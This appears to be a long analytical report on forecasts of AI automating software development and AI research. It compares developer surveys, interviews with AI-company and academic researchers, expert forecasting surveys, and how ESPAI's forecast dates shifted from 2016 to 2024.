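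Contest systems also benefit from quick feedback. Ginsburg describes a small Nemotron model that scored 291 points on the 2025 IOI problems after training, well short of gold. It reached 468, enough for gold, when the system around it repeatedly wrote solutions, evaluated them and used the feedback to improve them. The same approach can help a programmer fix a bug that a test catches in seconds, but not find out whether customers will still like a product next year.

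Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) predicts that 2026 was probably the last year people could realistically hope to beat the best AI in such a contest. It also says that human programmers aren't obsolete yet, which is consistent with the prediction if contests leave out enough of a programmer's job.

RE-Bench has some of the same limitations, even though its problems are closer to research. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are unusually "clean", with good feedback and little parallel work, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high score therefore doesn't show that machines could do an AI researcher's job.

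AI Digest's survey asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do everything people can, would arrive. Respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). AI Futures Project notes that the group's accuracy would "naively" suggest HLMI is on track for 2030, the group's median date. But the forecasters with later dates were at least as accurate, so their record supports a later arrival just as well.

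Epoch AI explains how two people can agree on next year's test scores but disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. One may think high scores mean AI is close to doing people's jobs, while the other thinks the tests miss most of what makes those jobs hard. If their score forecasts prove correct, neither has to change her mind about HLMI.

AI Digest also asked about revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the result was nearly twice that, at $30.4 billion, even though respondents had been roughly right about most test scores. This counts against assuming that AI always becomes useful more slowly than its test scores suggest, though customers may have been paying for tools that help programmers rather than replace them.

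## Do software developers expect AI to replace them?

Most software developers don't think AI threatens their current job. When Stack Overflow (2025) asked them, 64% said it didn't, 15% said it did and 21% weren't sure. Developers seem less secure about their careers. In the summer of 2026, just over a quarter of respondents to another survey thought they would probably have to change careers within five years. Neither survey's answers give a date for automating programmers, so they can't be compared with forecasts of the year by which automation has a 50% chance of happening.

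### Who asks, and what

Stack Overflow runs the largest survey with a direct question about job loss. The 2025 edition collected 49,009 responses between 29 May and 23 June (Waters, *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*, 2026). The 2026 edition collected 30,903 between 23 June and 5 August. Stack Overflow recruits respondents through its own site, blog and mailing list, so they are volunteers rather than a random sample of developers (Libnanews, *Developers*, 2026).

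Other organisers have asked about careers or about AI's risks in general. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,463 people between 5 July and 5 September. ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* describes a survey by Adaptavist, a technology company, of 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The State of Web Dev AI survey had 7,258 respondents in 2026. Its organisers warn that developers who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to fill in a survey about it, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026).

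| Question or topic | Survey | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" | Stack Overflow, 2025 | 36,000 | 15% yes, 21.3% not sure, 63.6% no |
| Chance of having to change careers within five years "due to reasons beyond your control" | Devographics, 2026 | 5,334 | 26% likely, 24% equally likely and unlikely, 50% unlikely |
| Whether AI is making software development a less attractive career | Adaptavist | 1,000 | Nearly half say yes |
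| The risks of AI | State of Web Dev AI, 2026 | Up to 7,258 | Job displacement comes first |

The last result comes from CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement* (2026), a short summary of a news article. It doesn't contradict Stack Overflow's 64%, because a developer can think job displacement is the biggest risk AI poses to society and still feel safe in her own job.

JetBrains, which sells coding tools to developers, including AI ones, also surveys developers every year. Its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) covers 24,534 developers who answered between April and June 2025. JetBrains weights the answers to correct for having too many of its own customers in the sample, but says some bias may remain. In its summary of the results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), JetBrains says developers' fears centre on losing control, and that they care about code quality and about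 still feeling competent as professionals. A developer could have all these worries about what the job will be like without expecting to be replaced.

### A small fall between 2024 and 2025

The share of developers who said AI was not a threat to their job fell from 68% in 2024 to 64% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) interprets this as a loss of confidence.

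With 36,000 answers, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a four-point fall. But different people volunteer each year, so the fall could come from a change in who responded rather than a change in opinion. For example, if 55% of beginners and 70% of experienced developers answered "no" in both years, an increase in beginners from 13% to 40% of respondents would lower the total from 68% to 64%. Nothing suggests a shift that large, and Stack Overflow noticed that its 2025 respondents were, if anything, more experienced. If experienced developers feel safer, this change in the sample would have hidden part of the fall.

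It isn't clear whether the fall continued in 2026. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey were concerned that AI might replace them. That looks like a small rise from the 15% who said "yes" in 2025, but TechRadar gives neither the question's wording nor the number of respondents. If respondents picked their concerns from a list, some who would have said "yes" to a direct question may have picked other concerns instead.

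The wording of Stack Overflow's question about trust in AI changed between 2025 and 2026, which may explain some of the reported increase in trust. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the 87% includes 48% who trust the output when they can easily check it and 16% who trust it only for low-risk work. In 2025, Stack Overflow had asked respondents whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. A developer who uses AI for small jobs and checks everything could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and counted towards the 87% in 2026 without changing her mind.

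The 2026 figures on AI use are also hard to compare with earlier ones. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the share of developers using AI tools as 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* notes that in 2026 Stack Overflow reworded the question and stopped asking respondents whether they were professional developers. Use has almost certainly kept growing, but the size of the latest increase is uncertain.

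### Keeping a job while the occupation shrinks

Asking developers about "your current job" can get a very different answer from asking how many developers there will be, and both answers can be right. Suppose a firm has 100 developers, and 20 of them will retire or move elsewhere over the next five years. Because of AI, the firm hires only five replacements. It then has 85 developers, or 15% fewer, but it hasn't dismissed anyone, so all 100 could have truthfully said that AI was no threat to their current job.

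In this example, the 15 people the firm would otherwise have hired lose out. They don't have jobs at the firm, so a question about current jobs doesn't cover them. Many of them would be young, and some might never become developers.

AI may already be reducing the number of jobs for young software developers in the US. *KI klaut jungen Programmierern die Jobs*, an article in the Austrian newspaper *Heute*, cites a Stanford study that found employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20% since late 2022, while experienced developers remained in demand. According to the article, companies are leaving posts unfilled rather than making mass layoffs. Higher interest rates or too much hiring in earlier years could explain some of the fall. But if AI is responsible for much of it, most developers could have been right to say in 2025 that their own jobs were safe, even as AI was making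 it harder for newcomers to find work.

Outside forecasters on Metaculus expect about 11% fewer US developers in 2035 than in 2025. This is compatible with a survey in which 64% of developers see no threat, because the firm in the example would have shrunk by more than 11% without dismissing anyone.

Many employers, another group of outsiders, report staff shortages. The *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026), written by a Northern Arizona University researcher and two colleagues at the Linux Foundation, describes "Not a jobs crisis, but a skills crisis". In its survey, 47% of employers reported too few staff in AI and 40% in cybersecurity. The Linux Foundation sells training, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A shortage of AI and security specialists also wouldn't stop a company from hiring fewer ordinary programmers.

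### Expecting to change careers

The Devographics question is the closest of these to a forecast because it has a deadline. Of the 5,334 people who answered, 23% thought it very unlikely that they would have to change careers within five years, and 27% somewhat unlikely. Another 24% chose the middle option, 18% thought it somewhat likely and 8% very likely.

Converting these answers to a probability requires assigning a number to each option. If the five options stand for 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, developers on average see a 41% chance of having to change careers by 2031. But people often choose a middle option when they have no idea. If that option is counted as 20% instead of 50%, the average drops to 34%.

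Both figures are far above the 6.6% fall in US developer jobs that Metaculus forecasters expect by 2030. But Devographics' question isn't limited to AI. Illness, a recession or the closure of the only large employer in town would also count, and a developer can be forced out of the occupation without the number of jobs falling if someone else takes over her job. Nearly one in ten respondents had been laid off in the previous nine months, so they had reasons to worry even without considering what AI might do by 2031.

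Developers with grievances about work may also be more likely than contented ones to volunteer for a survey that covers burnout and bad management.

### Which tasks developers give to AI

Many more developers use AI to write code than to run the finished software. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

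These percentages are not forecasts of which tasks AI will be able to do. A developer may keep AI away from production systems because it makes mistakes there or because her company forbids it. JetBrains asks which tasks developers are most and least likely to delegate to AI, which is closer to a question about the future, but the answers still depend partly on personal preference. Someone who enjoys designing software may want to keep doing it long after AI can do it better.

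How developers divide work with AI may help explain why so many feel their jobs are safe. Only 7% of Stack Overflow's 2026 respondents trusted AI with many tasks including important decisions, which leaves much of the work to people. Nearly 70% of the developers in Adaptavist's survey said that overseeing AI agents was already an explicit part of their daily role, and 44% thought AI was making core engineering skills less important. A developer who expects her job to become supervising agents could reasonably answer either "yes" or "no" when asked whether AI threatens it.

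### Experience, country and use of AI

In Adaptavist's survey, mid-career developers were the unhappiest about AI. If they could, 44% of them would get rid of it at work, compared with 31% of early-career developers. About 30% of all respondents said AI was already harming their career progression. The share among mid-career developers must have been higher, because only 26% of early-career developers and 27% of experienced ones said so.

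This doesn't necessarily conflict with the fall in employment among young US developers. A survey of working developers includes only the beginners who found a job, and they may feel fairly secure because they are past the hardest stage. To measure AI's effect on beginners' prospects, a survey would also have to include people who applied for programming jobs and didn't get one.

Experience makes little difference to whether developers like AI tools. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 63% of developers with one to five years of work experience viewed them favourably, as did 63% of those with five to ten years and 60% of those with more than ten.

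In 2026, 71% of people who used AI daily had a favourable view of it, compared with 62% of all respondents. Daily use may have improved some people's opinions, but developers who dislike AI are also less likely to use it every day. Developers can also like AI tools and still worry about their jobs. In the State of Web Dev AI survey, 74% said AI tools were integral to their work, yet job displacement ranked first among the risks.

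There is less evidence on differences between countries. Stack Overflow's published results for 2025 break down job satisfaction by country, but give only a worldwide figure for the question about AI as a threat. JetBrains' *Life and work* (2025) reports that developers' views of their local job market vary by region and career stage, but does not link these differences to AI. A breakdown by country would also need careful interpretation, since a German developer might feel safer than an American one simply because she is harder to fire.

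### Why the answers don't give a date

Unlike ESPAI's questions about occupations, Stack Overflow's question about whether AI threatens jobs gives no time frame, doesn't ask for a probability, and doesn't instruct respondents to separate what AI can do from what employers will do with it.

Without these, a developer who answers "yes" doesn't necessarily expect automation sooner than one who answers "no". Suppose a developer named Farid thinks AI will be able to do his whole job by 2030, but he answers "no" because he plans to retire in 2029. Another developer, Greta, doubts that AI will be able to do hers before 2060, but she answers "yes" because her manager has read about AI and wants to cut the team next year.

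The word "threat" also mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be. Suppose two developers both see a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within five years. The one with savings and a partner with a steady income might say AI is not a threat, while the one who supports a family alone might say it is, because losing his job would be much worse for him.

Mood probably affects the answers as well. The share of Stack Overflow respondents who were unhappy at work rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in 2026. Unhappy developers may find it easier to imagine losing their jobs, regardless of how much they know about AI.

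Stack Overflow could fix much of this by asking a few thousand randomly chosen respondents ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question, with software developer as the occupation. Also asking them how likely they are to lose their own jobs by 2031 would show how strongly the two beliefs are correlated.

### How much do developers know about their own replacement?

Developers have a big advantage over outsiders because they know what the job involves. They have dealt with undocumented systems that nobody dares to change, and with AI-written code that, as Waters describes it, looks plausible and compiles but still wastes time.

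Experiments give some support to the idea that this local knowledge matters, because the effect of AI tools seems to vary a lot with the kind of work. Libnanews describes three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which those who used an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks a week. METR found the opposite effect in 2025 among 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but in 2025 a developer who maintained a large old project may have had good reason to feel safer than one who wrote small new features, and an outsider wouldn't have known about that difference.

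Developers know their job well, but that doesn't tell them how fast AI will improve. In 2025, 64% said that AI was no threat, and nearly 72% said that generating whole applications from prompts was not part of their professional work, so many were judging AI by how it handled smaller tasks. Libnanews reported that by August 2026 Uber attributed more than 70% of its proposed code changes to AI agents, though its engineers still helped check them. The changes differ greatly in size, so this doesn't mean that agents do 70% of the work. Still, developers who had based their answers on the tools of early 2025 would have had good reason to reconsider.

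Managers, not developers, decide how many developers a company employs. A developer may know more than her manager about what AI can do but less about next year's budget, and the budget could matter more to whether she keeps her job.

Self-interest could bias developers' answers in either direction. Developers may be too confident because they don't want to believe that a skill they spent years learning will soon be worth little. They may also exaggerate their alarm if they want their employers to adopt AI more slowly. The survey results alone can't show which effect is stronger, because there is no outcome yet to compare them with.

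Stack Overflow's sample could also lean towards developers who feel their jobs are safe. Developers who lost their jobs and left the occupation have little reason to visit a programming site, so they are unlikely to see the survey invitation. In 2025, under 5% of respondents were out of work. Developers who rely on AI for nearly everything may be missing too, since 64% of people in the 2026 survey said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. It is hard to guess whether these heavy users feel more or less threatened than others.

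A better test would follow the same people over time. Stack Overflow could ask 5,000 developers in 2027 how likely they are to lose their job to AI within two years, then contact them again in 2029 and compare their answers with what happened. It would have to try to find those who had stopped working as developers, because their answers would matter most.

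## Why do researchers at AI companies expect automated research sooner than academics?

In 25 interviews conducted in 2025, researchers at the leading AI companies were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated AI research. Larger surveys find a much smaller difference in the same direction. Part of the gap is probably because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join these companies, where they work among colleagues who agree with them. Company researchers also see new models early, which could explain a difference of a few years but probably not decades.

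### What the interviews found

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven worked at a frontier AI company, four had left one, nine were at universities, and five worked at nonprofits or other companies. One of the seven at frontier companies plans around METR's time horizon doubling every four months.

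The interviewers asked whether there is already a fairly clear, continuous path to automating AI research or large obstacles remain. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path. Academics were more divided, and several named major obstacles. People who had left a frontier company also had mixed views, while most researchers at nonprofits and other companies saw major obstacles.

The interviewers didn't ask for the year by which participants thought automated research was 50% likely. Someone who sees no major obstacles will usually expect it earlier, but could still think it will take twenty years. The interviews are therefore only indirect evidence that company researchers expect automated research sooner than academics do.

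Some participants didn't fit the pattern. One professor described AI searching through the many choices that go into training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, but still expected AI to find much more efficient ways to do the initial training of models within a year or two. The student expected slower progress in fields like drug discovery, where testing an idea in a laboratory takes months or years.

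Field and colleagues found seven participants through their publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. Because the sample wasn't random and they looked for people who would disagree with each other, the share of participants with a given view is weak evidence of that view's share among all researchers.

The groups are also tiny. Suppose, hypothetically, that six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. If working at a company made no difference, a gap at least that large in the companies' favour would still arise by chance about 12% of the time.

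The classification of the answers also adds uncertainty. Field alone sorted the participants' remarks into themes, with no second reader to compare with. For the charts, including the one on obstacles, Field and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude classify each transcript. Their published example of the instructions to Claude, which is for a different question, includes the type of organisation the participant worked for. If the instructions for the question about obstacles also included this, Claude might have read a vague answer as more confident when it came from a company researcher. Field and colleagues could check this by removing the organisation type and running the classification again.

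### A smaller gap in the surveys

The best numerical comparison comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. The paper surveyed 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

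Participants estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge AI progress by 2030 to be slow, moderate or rapid. The scenarios closely resemble those in LEAP's first survey. The rapid scenario covers programming and research, but also robots that can help in any home or factory, so someone could expect automated AI research by 2030 and still give this scenario a low probability.

In February 2026, LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey. LEAP treats computer scientists as a separate group, so its results are more useful for comparing companies with universities. The table shows the median chance of the rapid scenario.

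| Group | Survey by Karger and colleagues | LEAP | Middle half of LEAP answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 15% | 23% | 12% to 30% |
| Computer scientists | Not included | 15% | 10% to 25% |
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 15% to 29% |

In LEAP, the group that includes company staff gave rapid progress a median chance of 23%, compared with 15% among computer scientists. Company staff would be expected to give the higher figure, but the two groups' answers overlap heavily. Karger and colleagues also conclude that people in their own survey disagree more within groups than the groups disagree with each other.

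Both surveys combine company staff with policy researchers, which could hide a larger gap. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the combined group of 52 gave rapid progress an average chance of 16.1%, which limits how large that gap could be. If the policy researchers answered like the economists, who averaged 14%, the company staff must have averaged about 18%. Even if every policy researcher had answered 0%, the company staff would have averaged only 31%.

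The company staff who completed the survey may be more cautious than their colleagues. It took eight hours on average, and fewer than 2% of the staff invited completed it. The pay was $100 an hour, which might not attract a well-paid researcher who thinks the next two years will decide the future of AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss the most extreme expectations of rapid progress.

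Many of the participants also didn't work at the best-known AI companies. Karger and colleagues invited engineers and researchers from a wide range of AI companies, including heavily funded startups that apply other companies' models. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts who answered LEAP's first three surveys worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

LEAP's computer scientists gave rapid progress a lower chance than the company and policy group did, but expected larger effects if it happened. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast for annual US economic growth around 2030 was 5%, compared with 4% for the company and policy group and 3% for the economists. A general tendency to give modest forecasts therefore can't fully explain why the computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely.

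### The part they disagree about

Company and university researchers largely agree on which parts of AI research will be automated first. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 participants described a similar sequence in which AI first helps with programming, then does parts of the research by itself, and eventually makes scientific discoveries.

Earlier studies interviewed even fewer people about the same division of work. Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how the tasks in AI research differ and when AI would be able to do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers to imagine fully automated AI research, and discussed where AI would speed up progress and what would still hold it back.

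In the 2025 interviews, 15 participants distinguished between generating research ideas and carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected generating ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought the difficulty was mostly in evaluation, because AI can easily produce a thousand ideas but someone still has to work out which three are worth testing.

One company researcher thought models were starting to get good enough at judging their own work. Until recently, he said, they couldn't rank their own answers, and once they can evaluate their work well enough, progress will no longer have to wait for people. The PhD student who doubted that AI would have groundbreaking ideas, however, said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even people with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. In the student's view, models may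 be especially bad at recognising the exceptions because they tend to learn what is typical in their training data.

This disagreement could explain a large difference in forecast dates. If the ability to evaluate ideas improves along with coding, automated research could follow soon after automated programming. If it requires a different kind of AI, the gap could last decades, and high scores on coding tests would be little help in predicting how long.

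### Seeing new models first

Company researchers can use new models before the public does. OpenAI, for example, reported spending six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that much of the divide comes from first-hand experience of how fast AI has improved. People inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years ago, as well as the mistaken arguments that progress would stop.

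Outsiders can see most of the same progress a few months later. A professor who used ChatGPT in 2022 and a coding agent in 2025 also knows how much AI improved in between, and can read the old predictions as easily as anyone at OpenAI.

Even a short delay in seeing new evidence can matter when forecasts are changing quickly. ESPAI's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 waves, so someone who saw the evidence six months before everyone else might have given a date five or six years earlier than theirs. The date moved only five years between 2023 and December 2024, so the same six months would have made a difference of about two years. Early access could therefore explain a modest gap, but not one of several decades.

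The mixed views of former company researchers are also weak evidence against this explanation. They have seen unreleased models too, so if that experience were decisive, they should mostly agree with their former colleagues. But there were only four of them, and some may have left because they were never convinced.

Early access could matter more in the future. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to use models that can do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected a public release. A common argument was that selling such a model would help competitors catch up. Another was that a company might gain more from using its computing power for its own research than for serving customers. If companies do hold these models back, outsiders could fall years behind.

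### Using AI at work

Frontier companies use AI heavily in their own research, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Interviewees often described tools that multiplied their productivity, and one company researcher expected a future assistant to make his coding five times faster.

Someone who sees AI speed up coding every day could easily overestimate how much of the research has been automated. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's week and AI makes it five times as fast. Coding now takes 8% of the old week and everything else still takes 60%, so she finishes the same work in 68% of the time, which makes her research only about 1.5 times as fast. Workers may also overestimate such gains, as METR warned about its survey.

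Academics can buy many of the same tools, so access alone doesn't explain the difference in forecasts. But companies may get more out of the tools because they can afford to run many AI agents at once and can adapt their models to their own code. A university group with a small computing budget might use AI mainly to tidy up scripts and never see it run a hundred experiments overnight.

A survey could test this explanation by asking researchers both how much they use AI and when they expect automated research. If academics who use AI agents all day give the same dates as company researchers, daily experience would be a good explanation for the gap. If they still give much later dates, something else must separate the two groups.

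### Believers join, and doubters leave

Some company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in rapid progress often leave universities to work at frontier companies. This could create a large gap between the two groups' forecasts even if nobody changed their mind.

Suppose 1,000 researchers finish their doctorates, and 300 of them expect automated research soon. If 30% of those 300 join frontier companies, compared with 10% of the other 700, the companies hire 90 people who expect it soon and 70 who don't. People who expect it soon then make up 56% of the company researchers but only 25% of the researchers elsewhere. A survey would show a large difference between the groups, even though nobody had learned anything about AI from working at a company.

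Colleagues could then widen the gap. All the current company researchers interviewed said they regularly talked at work about AI improving itself, and that this was encouraged. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised their worries about it themselves. Participants also said people at similar institutions tend to think alike. A new employee who thinks automated research is likely in 15 years may start saying five after regularly hearing that from colleagues, while one who keeps saying 40 may leave.

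The believers could still be right. They may have joined because they noticed early how quickly AI was improving, in which case the companies hired the better forecasters. The experts and superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in past tournaments would have done better by listening to such people.

Surveying the same researchers before and after they move to an AI company would show how much of the gap predates the move. LEAP could in principle do this, but few of its members are likely to join a frontier company while the panel runs.

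Working in Silicon Valley may also explain as much of the gap as working at a company does. A professor from China told the interviewers that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't believe in an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese AI companies mostly want to build useful products and make money. European participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the UK. If they are right, working at an AI company isn't enough to make people expect automated research soon.

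These are a few people's impressions, and they don't fully agree with the ESPAI results, in which respondents who studied in Asia gave earlier dates for HLMI. But many of those respondents may have since moved abroad, and a person can expect human-level AI soon without expecting an intelligence explosion.

### Money and promises

Sceptical participants pointed out that frontier companies depend on investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate what their AI can do. OpenAI, for example, has publicly said it plans to build automated researchers that improve AI further. A startup founder said AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, so they must manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue.

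The incentive is much weaker in an anonymous interview. A researcher at Anthropic can't raise the company's share price by telling Field that she sees no major obstacles, because readers won't know where she works. Participants could also check their quotations before publication, so they had little reason to speak as they would in public.

Public statements by executives seem bolder than the anonymous forecasts. Karger and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as suggesting that AI could push US unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The company staff and policy researchers in their survey gave a median forecast of 8% for 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. The comparison is loose, because Amodei was warning of a possible outcome and about half of the group were policy researchers. It still suggests that executives' public statements are not a reliable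 measure of what people in the industry expect.

Money could also affect what researchers sincerely believe. Someone whose shares will be worth millions if automated research arrives soon may be more easily convinced that it will, and answering a survey anonymously doesn't remove that bias.

Fear for their jobs might push researchers' forecasts toward later dates, since they are predicting the end of their own occupation. Many participants also considered automated AI research one of the most serious risks from AI, but this doesn't rule out a commercial motive. A company that only wanted to impress customers would probably not encourage its staff to dwell on the risk, yet a warning that AI may soon be dangerously powerful can also make the company's products sound impressive.

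### Caution in universities

Social and financial pressures may make academics too cautious. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that people who bring up an intelligence explosion at a university risk being treated as "a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work said that academics assume anyone who isn't criticising an idea doesn't know enough about it.

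These pressures affect what academics say in public more than what they write in an anonymous survey. A professor who expects automated research by 2030 can say so in ESPAI without risking a grant, so when another professor answers 2070, fear of ridicule is probably not the reason.

The pressures could still make her answer worse by discouraging her from thinking about the question. Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about automated research at all. Someone who has never discussed it may just pick a date that feels respectable, while a company researcher has heard the arguments many times.

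Academics also have a sensible reason for caution, because AI researchers have made grand promises for decades and many of those promises failed. That record is a reason to doubt predictions about AI in general, but it doesn't identify any particular obstacle to automating research.

Some of the evidence about academic culture comes from people who left academia or never agreed with its culture. Company researchers may remember their old departments as more closed-minded than they were, and academics may imagine companies as more cynical than they are.

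### Different definitions

Two researchers who agree on how AI will develop can give very different dates for automated research if they define the term differently. The following definitions all appear in surveys or interviews on the subject.

| Milestone | What AI has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Research automation in the interviews | "Meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models |
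| An earlier, stricter version of the same term | Replace any remote research and development worker at a leading AI company |
| An AI researcher's job in ESPAI | Do the whole job better and more cheaply than people |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) in an earlier survey of experts | Do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists |

The last definition comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). The second comes from the writer Daniel Eth. Field and colleagues loosened that definition so that participants could describe the future they had in mind.

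AI arguably meets the first definition already, since a model that writes most of a company's code is contributing to the company's next model. The stricter definitions could take much longer to meet. One company researcher expected automated research to look like a growing supply of labour, with no clear starting point. Someone who thinks this way could reasonably say that it is already happening, while a professor using ESPAI's definition says 2060.

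Differing definitions are therefore a good explanation for gaps between separate surveys, or between a survey and a company announcement. They are a less convincing explanation for differences within the interviews, because all participants received the same definition, although it was loose enough that they could still have pictured different things.

LEAP gave everyone the same detailed description of rapid progress and found only a small gap. This fits the idea that much of the apparent disagreement comes from vague terms. But the gap could also be small because LEAP mixes company staff with policy researchers, or because its scenario covers robots and novels as well as research.

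### Comparing answers from different years

People often compare a recent statement by an AI company with the latest published survey of researchers, whose responses may be much older. The responses in ESPAI's December 2024 wave, for example, were already old when it came out. Even if a company researcher and a professor had always agreed with each other, the company researcher would have seemed more optimistic in September 2026, because her answer was new and the professor's was almost two years old.

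Even a few months between surveys might affect the forecasts. The median economist in LEAP's February 2026 survey gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the survey of economists that Karger and colleagues began in October. They think the timing may have contributed to the difference, but the two surveys also had different participants.

All the interviews took place within the same two months, so old data can't explain the divide they found. But old data can make the divide look much larger than it is when readers compare a company's latest announcement with ESPAI's published dates.

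### Early dates outside the companies

Some people who don't work for AI companies also expect advanced AI soon. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. ESPAI's respondents gave 2042 for HLMI in December 2024. AGI and HLMI are defined differently, and the safety group answered 14 months later, but both terms describe very capable AI.

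The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most of the people surveyed also expected AGI-like systems within a few years. They included policymakers and military planners as well as technical experts, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026).

Commercial interest in selling AI and daily work with unreleased models can't fully explain these dates, because a military planner probably has neither. A few of the safety leaders may work at AI companies, though.

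Both surveys could still overrepresent people who expect AGI soon. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to become a leader in AI safety, just as they have little reason to join OpenAI. The national security survey was run in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and people who take those dangers seriously may have been more willing to answer.

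The safety leaders' forecasts therefore give some support to the idea that people who choose careers in advanced AI commonly expect early dates. Most academics who publish at AI conferences have not made that choice. They may work on medical images or faster algorithms, and AI that does its own research could have little to do with their daily work.

### Company researchers missing from the averages

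ESPAI's authors think their survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier AI companies, because these companies publish less of their work. If company researchers expect advanced AI sooner, including too few of them makes the survey's forecast dates later.

Company researchers' forecasts probably have a modest effect on the overall average. Suppose 5% of the respondents in December 2024 worked at frontier companies and gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2042. If the overall average was 50%, everyone else must have averaged about 48%. If company researchers had made up 20% of the sample instead, the overall average would have been about 55%. Judging by how steeply the average rose around its midpoint in the 2023 wave, that would bring the 50% year forward by two to ten years. Company researchers would have to make up a much larger share of the sample to move it by decades.

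It isn't obvious what share of a survey's respondents should come from frontier companies. These companies employ only a small part of the world's AI researchers, so a survey that represents the whole field should include relatively few of their researchers. Someone who wants the best forecast might give those researchers more weight because they know the most capable models best, or less because they have a lot to gain from being right.

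## How did the forecasts move after 2022?

Most forecast dates for advanced AI moved much earlier after 2022. By December 2024, ESPAI respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 18 years earlier than respondents had in mid-2022, and full automation of labor 66 years earlier. On Metaculus, the forecast date for general AI moved about eight years earlier between 2023 and 2025, then later for a while, then earlier again in the autumn of 2026.

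ESPAI has no such series for programmers. According to AI Impacts, its forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher moved in the same direction, by about 25 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### ESPAI's dates in four waves

Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three waves, and Portfolio reports the ones for December 2024. The wait is the number of years from the wave to the 50% year.

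| Wave | HLMI | Wait for HLMI | Full automation of labor | Wait for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

AI Impacts gave 2059 for HLMI in its first summary of the 2022 wave, a wait of 37 years, and Portfolio repeats that date. Grace and colleagues later gave 2060, but they still mention 37 years in the same paper. Rounding probably explains the difference, because about 37 and a half years from the summer of 2022 is around New Year 2060.

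The 2016 date for full automation of labor is easier to get badly wrong because two measures give different dates. In Grace and colleagues' paper on that wave, the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was 100 years, or 2116, while the average of the fitted curves gives 2136. By coincidence, the fitted curves in 2023 also give 2116, so a writer who mixes the two measures could conclude that nothing had changed in seven years. The median answer fell from 100 years in 2016 to 70 in 2023.

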